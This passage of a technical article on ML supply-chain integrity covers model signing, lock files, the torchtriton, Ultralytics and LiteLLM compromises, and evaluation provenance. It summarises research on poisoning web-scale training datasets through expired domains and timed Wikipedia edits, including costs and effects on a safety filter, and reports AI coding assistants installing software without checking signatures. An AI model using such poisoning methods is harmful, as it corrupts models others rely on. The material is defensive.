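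IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore's keyless method but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Users again have to verify the signatures themselves. As long as the feature is experimental, a missing signature isn't clear evidence of an attack.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. The hub acts as the identity provider, requests a certificate for the uploader's account, checks the signature and displays the result. Publishers would find this much easier than a separate signing step. But an intruder who controlled the hub could request certificates in any uploader's name, so the signature would protect users against a bad mirror but not against the hub itself. The uploader could still notice an unauthorized signature by checking Rekor. CoSAI recommends signing as close as possible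 to the model's creation, which would also let users detect changes made between training and upload.

Hugging Face supports signatures on Git commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found no stated signing policy on Hugging Face, whereas Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. The Hugging Face download steps described in the previous section don't include a signature check, and neither do Ollama's or PyTorch Hub's. The developers of model-signing intended their library for direct use in hubs and in frameworks such as PyTorch, but no major loader appears to verify OMS signatures by default.

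Companies that run models on their own servers have more options. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, the software that manages containers across many machines. He concluded that some publishers sign their models, but that checking the signatures on the serving side is still manual. For models in ordinary online storage, KServe's download component fetches the files after Kubernetes has approved the job, so tools that check container signatures don't check the weights.

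Sigstore offers an add-on that verifies an OMS signature before a model server starts, and Red Hat includes it in a commercial product. The add-on works only on jobs an administrator has labelled and files already on disk, and it can't check a pinned digest. Kliukovkin has proposed adding both digest and signature checks to KServe's download component. The proposal was still under review when he published his paper in July 2026.

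His measurements suggest that speed isn't a good reason to leave the checks out. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading them again afterwards added up to 53%. But the proposed check would run only once, so if the model server crashed and restarted within the same job, it would load the files from disk without another check.

AI coding assistants increasingly install software for their users, but they can't be relied on to verify signatures. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 2,114 trials in which assistants dealt with research software. They opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 trials and verified none. The trials covered software packages, not model weights. Because the result depended on what the surrounding program allowed the assistant to do, the paper recommends building the check into that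 program instead of choosing a more expensive model.

### Signed weights and quantized copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the files that the original publisher signed. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits into less memory. Often someone other than the original developer makes the copy and distributes it in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp. The copy's digests all differ from those of the signed files, so the original signature can't verify it.

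The person who makes a quantized copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who made it. To connect the copy to the signed original, someone else has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything an independent person would need to reproduce the files, including the compiler and its settings. GGUF has no field for this information, which partly explains the result. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 repositories, so the necessary inputs often exist even though the full build instructions weren't recorded.

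Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that had published their inputs. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information alone. They also needed a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds its calculations and, for some models, the exact number of bits used in each part. With these details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight on ARM processors.

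This makes checking quantized copies look practical for publishers who are willing to record their build details. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on all the platforms they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse by a standard measure. Until publishers do one or the other, a user of a popular GGUF file can pin its digest or check its maker's signature, but usually can't verify that it was made from the signed original.

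## Pinning training software and training data

A model's weights usually come from one publisher, but the software that trains or runs it comes from many. A training script may import ten Python packages that depend on others, so the installation can easily contain a hundred. Most come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public server for Python packages. Each package can run code with the user's full permissions, so checking the weights achieves little if one package is malicious.

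### Lock files

Developers usually request a package by name, perhaps with a range of acceptable versions. pip, Python's standard installer, chooses a version, reads which other packages that version needs, and does the same for each of those until it has found them all.

Pinning only the packages that the script imports leaves their dependencies open to substitution. A package lists its dependencies by name and version range, without digests. If package A depends on package B, an attacker can publish a malicious version of B without changing A, and pip will install it alongside the pinned A.

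A lock file closes this gap by listing every direct and indirect dependency with its exact version and the digests of its files, much as a manifest lists the digests of the files in a model release.

Several tools create lock files. The installer uv records the address, size and SHA-256 digest of each package file, and pip-compile adds digests if the user passes `--generate-hashes`. Developers sometimes use `pip freeze` to create lock files, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that it records only names and versions.

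A version number is a weaker pin than a digest because a project can add files to an existing version. Until recently, an attacker with a PyPI project's credentials could have added a malicious file to a years-old release. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, whom Willison quotes, announced in July 2026 that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Larson knew of no case of anyone abusing the old rule.

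The tool that makes a lock file normally gets the digests from PyPI, so the lock file is only as trustworthy as the files PyPI was offering when the tool ran.

### What pip's hash-checking mode refuses

By default, pip doesn't check for tampering by the server, according to pip's *Secure installs*. It compares each file with a digest in the download address, but PyPI supplies both the file and the digest.

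With the `--require-hashes` option, pip stops unless the user's own requirements file lists every package, including dependencies, with a digest. It also refuses version ranges, because a new release within the range would cause a confusing digest mismatch. It rejects MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-224 digests, except that, for historical reasons, a URL used to request a package can still include an MD5 digest.

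These rules are strict because an attacker needs only one unchecked package. Even without the `--require-hashes` option, a single digest in the file makes pip require digests for every package. Version 26.2 of pip added `--no-require-hashes`, which turns this requirement off for people who combine pinned packages with code from a local folder or a Git repository. pip then checks digests only where they exist, so a forgotten digest no longer causes an error. An early version of uv's source code uses the same lenient rule by default for requirements files and has a separate strict mode.

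*Use “pip install” safely* recommends adding two more options. `--no-deps` stops pip from looking for further packages, and `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source archives, which it would have to build on the user's machine.

pip's cache has a gap like the one in Hugging Face's client. When pip reuses a package that it built earlier from a source archive, it compares the pin with a saved record of that archive's digest. It doesn't hash the built package, so it wouldn't notice if somebody had altered the copy in the cache.

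### Several digests for one version

A Python package that contains compiled code needs a different ready-built file, called a wheel, for each operating system, processor type and often Python version. PyPI lists many wheels for version 5.0.1 of itk_filtering, part of an image-analysis toolkit, including a 54.7 MB wheel for Linux, a 39.5 MB wheel for macOS and a 24.2 MB wheel for Python 3.8 on Windows. Each wheel has its own digest, and a source archive would add another.

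A lock file for a team with different computers therefore needs several digests for a single version of a package. A developer can collect digests by running pip in strict mode and copying those it reports, but pip reports only the digest of the file it prefers for that computer, so a colleague with a Mac would get an error for a genuine file. Tools that record the digest of every file in the release avoid this error.

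pip's format lists digests after the version number without file names, so pip accepts any file that matches one of them. If the list includes the source archive, a hostile mirror can hide the wheels and offer only the archive. pip will verify the archive, then run its build script, which may download unpinned files. The `--only-binary` option prevents this.

Two installers can install different files from the same package, even when its digest is correct. Wheels are ZIP archives, and PyPI reported that uv unpacked some specially constructed archives differently from many other installers. A reviewer who used one installer could therefore approve a package that behaved differently under another. PyPI now rejects such archives and found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack.

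### What a lock file leaves out

Source packages are the largest gap in digest coverage in many Python installations. To build one, pip first installs the build tools the package requests, which the digests in the requirements file don't cover. The build script can then download any file. Some GPU packages download precompiled code this way to save users a long compilation. The source archive's digest covers the build script, but the downloaded code is verified only if the script checks it against a digest written into the script.

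Installing pip or uv is another gap, because it happens before either tool can read a lock file. Many projects tell users to download an installation script and run it immediately, which leaves no chance to compare its digest.

Other code is downloaded when training starts. Hugging Face's kernels library, for example, downloads compiled GPU routines from the hub while a program is running. A training script may also load Python files from a model repository, or have a data library fetch whatever its latest version needs. The lock file covers the library that makes the request but not the file it receives. A practical way to find these downloads is to install everything, disconnect the machine from the network and start the training run, then pin each download that fails.

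The GPU driver normally comes from the operating system's packages or the cloud provider's machine image rather than from Python packages, so an administrator has to pin it separately. Pinning it matters because the driver handles everything the GPU computes, and part of it runs with the highest privileges on the machine.

### Container digests and Nix

A container image can include the Python interpreter, the system libraries and everything the build scripts downloaded. Requesting the image by digest instead of by a movable tag such as `latest` pins all of these files.

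A container digest covers more software than a Python lock file does, but it only preserves what the build produced. If the build ran `pip install` without pins while PyPI was offering a malicious package, every machine that pulls the image by its digest will get the malicious package. A team should therefore use a lock file inside the build and a digest for the finished image. The digest does not cover the GPU driver, because a container shares the host's kernel, and NVIDIA's container software makes the host's driver libraries available inside the container when it starts.

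A signature on a container image is useful only if the user checks it with the right key. LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many language models, now signs its container images. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advises users to fetch the public key from a GitHub address that contains a full commit identifier because, it says, such identifiers are cryptographically immutable. But the verification command doesn't recompute the identifier, so the user still depends on GitHub to send the right file. Users of Hugging Face's Python client depend on the hub in the same way. It would be safer to save the key once, compare it with a copy from elsewhere, and use the saved file from then on.

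Nix, a package manager designed for reproducible builds, applies digests to the build process. A Nix recipe lists every input, including the compiler, and Nix names the result after a hash of the recipe and all its inputs. On Linux, Nix normally runs the build without network access, except for downloads whose digests the recipe gives in advance, and it rejects any content that doesn't match. This prevents the unpinned downloads that pip allows when it builds source packages.

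However, the hash in a Nix package's name usually covers the inputs, not the finished files. The same inputs can produce different bytes, for example if a compiler writes the current time into its output. An experimental mode names packages after their contents instead. Most Nix users also download finished packages from a public cache to avoid compiling them, so they trust the cache's signing key. Nix doesn't solve the driver problem on a machine that runs another operating system, and it is hard to learn. For most teams, a lock file and a container digest are probably a better use of their time.

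### The torchtriton package

PyTorch publishes experimental nightly builds on its own package server. In December 2022 these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed only from that server. Somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI package instead. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

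When a script imported the package, a program inside it collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them out through encrypted DNS queries, which many firewalls allow. According to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI under the new name.

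A lock file made before 25 December would have stopped the attack, because the attacker's torchtriton had a different digest from PyTorch's. Pinning only the main PyTorch package would not have stopped it, because that package was genuine and listed torchtriton as a dependency by name.

A lock file made during those five days would probably have recorded the digest of the stranger's package as the correct one. A reviewer could not have spotted the problem from the digest alone, but uv's format also records where each file came from, so a careful reviewer might have noticed a PyPI address where PyTorch's own should have been.

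### The Ultralytics library

Ultralytics makes an image-recognition library that had almost 60 million downloads by December 2024, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. That month, attackers exploited a known weakness in the project's automated GitHub workflow and planted code in a cache used to build releases. The project's own build system then built and published a package that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

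Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December and was available for about 12 hours, and that version 8.3.42 appeared the next day and was available for an hour. The developers had released 8.3.42 to fix the problem, but, as Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* explains, the attackers still had access to the build environment, so the new version contained the same malicious code. On 7 December the attackers published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an API token (a long-lived password for uploading packages) that the developers had not revoked.

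Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have kept installing it safely. But updating the lock file during the attack would have recorded the digest of a release containing the miner. Moving to the supposed fix would then have replaced that digest with one from another compromised release, and both releases would have passed every check.

The attackers put their code into the build, not the source repository, so a user who pinned a Git commit and built the library independently would probably have avoided the miner. That user would, however, have faced all the problems that come with source packages.

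### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers who had already compromised the security scanner Trivy used it to steal a PyPI token from LiteLLM's developers, who ran Trivy in their automated workflow. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of the library. In 1.82.8 the attackers also put the code in a .pth file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough. A machine could be compromised even if LiteLLM was an indirect dependency that the user's own code never used.

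LiteLLM says the attack lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI's figure is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute, so 40 minutes would allow only around 80,000 installations even if every one took the newest version.

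PyPI estimated from the same numbers that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time. Many were probably automated builds that reinstall everything on every run, so the number of affected organisations may be far smaller than the number of downloads.

A pin made before the attack would have prevented the installation. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies. Pinning an exact version number would also have been enough here and in the Ultralytics case, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged. A digest also protects against someone replacing the file for a version the user has already chosen.

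A lock file updated during those two and a half hours would have recorded the digest of a malicious release. PyPI's quarantine would have stopped later downloads from PyPI, but a company mirror could have kept supplying a saved copy of the release, which would have passed the digest check. After such an attack, a team needs to search its lock files and mirrors for the bad versions. LiteLLM helped by publishing digests for 20 earlier package releases and 20 container images after comparing each with its source code. Its table shows only the first 16 characters of each digest, which is enough for a search but not for a pin.

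LiteLLM's developers might also have avoided the theft by pinning the scanner. PyPI advises projects to lock the packages their release workflows use and to refer to other people's workflow code by Git commit instead of by tag.

### Waiting before pinning

These attacks mostly harmed people who installed new files within hours or days of release. PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting in both uv and pip that makes the installer ignore recently uploaded packages. If a team applies it when updating a lock file, other people have time to find a malicious release before the team pins it.

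A three-day wait would have excluded the malicious LiteLLM releases and Ultralytics 8.3.41. It would probably not have been enough for torchtriton, which stayed on PyPI for about five days. The copy that the earliest victims installed would have been old enough to install by 28 December. A one-week wait would have excluded all three.

Cooldowns can also delay security fixes, although Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, and users can do the same by hand. Skipping it can be dangerous. Anyone who did so to get the Ultralytics fix, version 8.3.42, would have installed the miner again. Cooldowns also rely on somebody else finding the problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload, and there might have been fewer if every user had been waiting. Professional scanners reduce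 this reliance on other users because they can examine packages without using them as dependencies.

A cooldown protects against a compromised publisher on an honest server, but not against a hostile mirror, because the upload time comes from the package server and a hostile mirror can falsify it.

### PyPI's support for attestations

PyPI accepts attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a project published a package file. It verifies each attestation and makes it available with the package. Attestations work with Trusted Publishing, in which a build service such as GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud Build or ActiveState proves its identity to PyPI and receives a short-lived token for one upload.

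The Ultralytics attack tested this system soon after its introduction. The first two malicious versions had valid attestations because the project's real workflow had built those versions. The developer Glenn Jocher at first said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, a security researcher who investigated the case, replied in a comment reproduced by Socket that the attack had not bypassed it, and that the attestations had helped by linking the packages to an exact source version and time. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) adds that the last two malicious versions had no attestations, which showed investigators that the attackers had used a token.

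An installer that expected an attestation from the project's usual workflow would have rejected the last two versions and accepted the first two. Attestations would have helped LiteLLM's users less. Its developers adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so users had no reason to find a missing attestation suspicious.

For now, users mostly must make this comparison themselves. In 2024 PyPI looked forward to tools that would record a package's expected origin and check it during installation. In April 2026 it still described attestations as a signal that lets users notice an unusual release, and pip's guide to secure installation covers only digests. Storing the expected workflow next to each digest in a lock file would be a sensible next step, because it would help when a team replaces an old pin.

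### Datasets made of web addresses

A dataset distributed as ordinary files can go through the same manifest check as weights. But publishers of many large image datasets distribute only an index of web addresses with a caption for each picture, to avoid storage costs and problems with copyright and privacy. Every user then downloads the pictures from thousands or millions of websites, any of which may have changed since the publisher collected the index.

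Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. When a domain name's registration lapses, anybody can buy the name and serve any picture at its addresses in the index, while the index stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different data.

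"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked for expired domains in ten datasets and checked what they would cost. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million images, 0.71% of the data was on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

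To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, recorded the requests, and returned an error message instead of pictures. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Control of 0.01% of the images is more than enough for some attacks. In a local test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the altered dataset. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack, because someone who buys a domain can't edit the captions in the index. The model misclassified the chosen target picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

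### The digest check and harmless changes

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues propose adding the SHA-256 digest of each original image to the index. The user's download program hashes each image and discards any that don't match. The index then works as a manifest, so a user who pins the index's own digest can download the images from anywhere. For LAION-400M, the digests take up about 13 GB.

The hash has to cover the image itself. LAION-5B, a larger dataset from the same organisation, once came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, which can't reveal whether the image has changed.

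The main difficulty is that websites recompress images, resize them or replace them with sharper versions for ordinary reasons, and any of these changes produces a new digest. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, probably almost all of them harmless, and left a third of the dataset.

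A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes one. But a perceptual hash doesn't stop an attacker, who can design a poisoned picture to have the expected value.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. A developer with billions of images may be able to discard most of them, although the remaining images will come disproportionately from websites that rarely change. A researcher who needs images of a rare subject may be unable to lose that many. Storing a copy of the original images, where the law and the budget allow, would be better because the digests would remain valid.

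### What dataset publishers have adopted

Publishers added SHA-256 digests to six of the ten datasets in the study after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The six were four LAION collections and two versions of Conceptual Captions. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper still had none.

Digests in the index help only if the download program checks files against them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets that already had digests, and found that only one script per dataset could check them. They also added a check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. A copy of its documentation on GitHub lists the option as off by default and recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe".

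Lists of addresses remain in use. LAION (2024) published Re-LAION-5B as links with text, after removing links to suspected child sexual abuse material from the original collection. One English version has more than 4,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Pins on datasets also need replacing, since a user pinned to the old index would keep requesting material from the links that LAION removed.

A user can pin the dataset after downloading it once, whatever the publisher provides. By default, img2dataset records the SHA-256 digest of every picture it receives. It also resizes and re-encodes the pictures before saving them, so these digests don't match the files that the training program will read. The user should hash the saved archives and put those digests in a manifest. This lets a colleague repeat the training on exactly the same data, but the manifest will also pin any poisoned pictures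 in the first download.

Datasets taken from Wikipedia have a similar weakness, even though their publisher distributes complete files. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but the snapshots that developers download are permanent. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make an edit just before. They estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. The snapshot would still match its digest, because the malicious edits would already be in it when it was published. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise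 the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

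## Pinning evaluations and joining them to weights and code

An evaluation is a program that asks a model questions and scores the answers. The score depends on the weights and everything else the program reads, so the names of the model and the benchmark are rarely enough to repeat the evaluation.

### What determines a score

| Input | A change that can alter the score |
|---|---|
| Weights | A quantized copy replaces the original |
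| Tokenizer and chat template | The evaluator leaves out the template |
| Prompts | Someone rewords the instructions |
| Few-shot examples (solved examples in the prompt) | A new random seed selects different ones |
| Test data | The dataset's owner corrects some answers |
| Scoring code | A new rule accepts "1/2" as well as "0.5" |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes the answers more random |
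| Limits and tools | The model gets more time or a code interpreter |
| Container and packages | A library update changes how the model's code runs |
| Judge model, if another model grades the answers | The judge's provider updates it |

Most of these are files, so a manifest can list them like any others. The evaluator can write the settings into a text file and hash that too. A judge model that runs on another company's servers is harder to pin, because the evaluator has no weights file to hash.

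### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on a set of unpublished games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents a test to a model and collects its responses.

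The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
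|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. With both harnesses at high effort, the gap grows from 37 points to 45. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, so a reader can't guess the effect of a missing setting.

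Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and admits making the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Part of the apparent progress came from the change of harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

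ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes both harnesses. ARC Prize also publishes its testing code, so a report could identify the harness by digest. But for the Provider Adapter, the digest would pin only ARC Prize's side of the test. The hidden reasoning is in a form ARC Prize can't read, and OpenAI could change how its models use that reasoning without changing ARC Prize's code.

### How the LM Evaluation Harness identifies a test

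The LM Evaluation Harness is an open-source program that runs many benchmarks on language models. It defines each test, or task, in a configuration file. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the file identifies the task's data by the name of a Hugging Face dataset or by a local path. The configuration has no field for a digest. The task's author can optionally pass extra arguments to the program that loads the data, and these could include a commit identifier.

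Each task has a version number, which its maintainers raise by hand when they make a breaking change to the configuration. If the dataset's owner corrects fifty answers on the hub, the version number stays the same.

A task's configuration can include a second configuration file and call Python functions stored beside it, for example to score the answers, so a pin has to cover all these files. A configuration file and the code's commit hash fix the code and the prompts, but not a dataset that the configuration identifies only by name. *Task Configuration*, the guide to the related harness lmms_eval, claims that these two let another researcher precisely replicate an evaluation setup, but such a dataset has to be pinned too.

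The few-shot examples can also change unexpectedly. If a task's author hasn't specified where to get them, the code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Class* uses the dataset's training split if the task's configuration names one, otherwise the validation split, and as a last resort the test questions. If the dataset's owner changes the examples in that split, the prompts may change even though nobody has edited the task.

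The harness's optional cache can cause the opposite problem. It saves finished prompts under a key made from the task's name, the number of examples and a few prompt settings. The key doesn't change when the data does, so someone using the cache could update the dataset and still test the model on the old questions.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points*, the harness records the code's Git commit, the random seeds, the generation settings, and details of the environment and tokenizer for each run. It also records the user's model arguments, but the documentation's example uses `revision=main`, a branch that the model's owner can move. The chat template is off by default, though the harness displays a warning if the model arguments contain "chat" or "inst".

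Some results files also include hashes. *results test*, a set of evaluation results on Hugging Face, has fields for hashes of the tasks and the chat template. Two researchers can compare such hashes afterwards to check whether they ran the same test. But a task's configuration provides no expected hash, so the harness can't reject the wrong data before the evaluation starts.

### What an Inspect log records

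Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its log format, described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, includes the task's version and arguments, the package versions, the sandbox, the generation settings, and the model used for each role, such as judge. It also has a field for the code's Git commit, with a flag for uncommitted changes. The flag is important because the commit identifier doesn't cover those changes.

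The log identifies the test data less exactly, recording the dataset's name, location, number of questions and question identifiers, but no digest. These fields stay the same if someone corrects an answer without changing the question's identifier. Inspect's function for loading Hugging Face datasets accepts a revision, which can be a branch name, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset* lists it as optional. The revision is also optional in a third harness, according to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*.

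An Inspect log can also contain every question, expected answer and model response. A digest of such a log pins the test data as the model received it, even if the dataset later changes. Inspect lets users edit scores after a run, so the evaluator should compute this digest last. Inspect's editing function keeps the earlier values, but someone could change the file in a text editor without leaving a history, so the evaluator should also sign the digest.

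Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for Inspect, has a clearer system of version numbers. In a version such as 3-A, the number changes when results stop being comparable, and the letter changes when the task's interface does. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* uses the example of MLE-bench, which tests models on data-science competitions. Between versions 3-A and 4-B, the maintainers raised the time limit for each competition. GPT-4o won medals in 18.2% of competitions under the old version and 31.8% under the new one.

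The documentation attributes the increase to the longer time limit. These percentages fit 4 and 7 medals in 22 competitions, and the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Readers can still use the version numbers to see that the two figures are not results of the same test.

To repeat an old result, the user installs Inspect Evals from the Git commit that contained the old version, which pins the evaluation code. In the documentation's example, however, the other packages are not pinned, and the model is identified only as "openai/gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI controls.

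### One manifest for a whole release

A publisher can close most of these gaps by putting the test into the same chain of digests as the model. The publisher of the four-file model in the earlier worked example now writes a sub-manifest for each of the project's four parts and a top manifest that lists them. These digests are also invented.

| Sub-manifest | Files it lists | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
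| weights | Weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template | 5d20c9ab… |
| training | Training code, settings, lock file and container digest | a7731e04… |
| data | Training data and the scripts that cleaned it | 2c9e60f8… |
| evaluation | Harness, task files, test data, scoring code, settings and container digest | b81f43d7… |

The top manifest has the digest e64a0b92…, which covers every file in the project. A client that has pinned this digest can check the top manifest, then the weights sub-manifest, then the four model files, without downloading any training data.

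If the publisher corrects one test question, the evaluation digest and the top digest change, but the weights digest doesn't. People who only want to run the model should pin the weights digest. If they pinned the top digest, their software would reject the unchanged model because of a correction to a test they never use.

Each score should be published outside the release manifest, as a separate attestation that refers to the weights and the test by their digests. Other people will keep testing the model after its release. A score also has to identify what the evaluator tested, and if it does so by the top digest, adding it to the release would change that digest. CoSAI likewise suggests computing a single root hash for a model so that other supply-chain documents can refer to it.

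### From a score back to the files

Suppose an evaluator reports that this model answered 71.4% of 1,000 questions correctly. The attestation contains the score, the weights digest 5d20c9ab…, the evaluation digest b81f43d7… and the digest of the complete log. A reader can trace the score in six steps:

1. Verify the signature, and confirm that it belongs to an evaluator the reader trusts.
2. Fetch the weights sub-manifest and check its digest. It lists the exact model files, including model.safetensors with the digest 91b4e07c….
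3. Fetch the evaluation sub-manifest and check it in the same way. It leads to the exact questions, prompts and scoring code.
4. Fetch the log, check its digest, and count the 714 correct answers.
5. Run the pinned scoring code on the answers in the log. This needs no graphics processor, and it should give 714 again unless the test uses a judge model.
6. Run the model on the questions in the pinned container.

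The answers in step 6 may differ slightly, because changing the type of GPU or the number of questions processed together can change how the calculations round. A second score of 71.1% would be unremarkable, but 60% would need an explanation.

The first five steps don't show that the model wrote the answers in the log. A dishonest evaluator could have written them by hand, and every digest would still match. Only step 6 tests this, and for a large model it requires expensive hardware.

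Scores that people publish on Hugging Face can be much harder to trace. They go into a file in the model's repository. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* requires the file to include the dataset's identifier, a task identifier and the score, but the dataset's commit hash and a cryptographic proof of the evaluation are optional.

### Who should sign each statement

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim states some other property, such as a benchmark score. The reader has to decide whether to trust the signer of each claim, so the best signer is whoever can know that the claim is true.

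| Statement | Signer |
|---|---|
| These four files are version 1.0 of the model | Model publisher |
| These files are version 3 of the benchmark | Benchmark's maintainer |
| This training run used this code and data and produced these weights | Service that ran the training |
| These weights scored 71.4% on this test | Evaluator |
| This 4-bit file came from these weights | Whoever converted it |

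If the publisher signs all five statements, readers must rely on the publisher alone for the score, and someone who steals the publisher's key can forge the entire record. The publisher can still sign the top manifest to show that the parts belong together. CoSAI notes that other parties can add claims about a model as separate attestations, so an evaluator doesn't need the publisher's permission to add one.

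CoSAI also recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication. If both contain the same weights digest, nobody altered the weights in between.

A company could check these statements automatically and run a model only if a particular evaluator has signed a score above 70%. The check has to specify the evaluation digest as well as the benchmark's name. Otherwise, a result from the Provider Adapter could satisfy a requirement the company wrote for the Standard harness.

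CoSAI expects consumers to trust a signer less after one of its claims turns out to be false. This gives an established testing laboratory a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter someone with a new account.

### Provenance levels

A provenance record is weak evidence if the training script writes it, because whoever controls the script can put anything in it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, rates build records by how hard they are to forge:

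- At level 1, a record of how the software was built exists, but it may be unsigned.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the user wrote.

The same levels could apply to model training. At level 3, a developer couldn't make the training service sign a false record of the code it ran. That would be much better than a statement in the model's description, but the service would have to isolate a job that may use thousands of GPUs for weeks.

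A high SLSA level doesn't mean the inputs were safe. The first malicious Ultralytics packages had valid attestations, and a training service would produce an equally accurate record for a run on poisoned data. SLSA also doesn't require a complete list of dependencies, even at level 3. If a training script downloads a dataset during the run, the record may omit it. Cutting off the network during training, as Nix does for most builds, would prevent such downloads.

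*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the chain so that it runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an IETF standard. Sharif submitted this first version in March 2026, with an expiry date of 2 October.

The draft defines five signed records, each containing a hash of an earlier one:

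1. The training-data record contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the documents.
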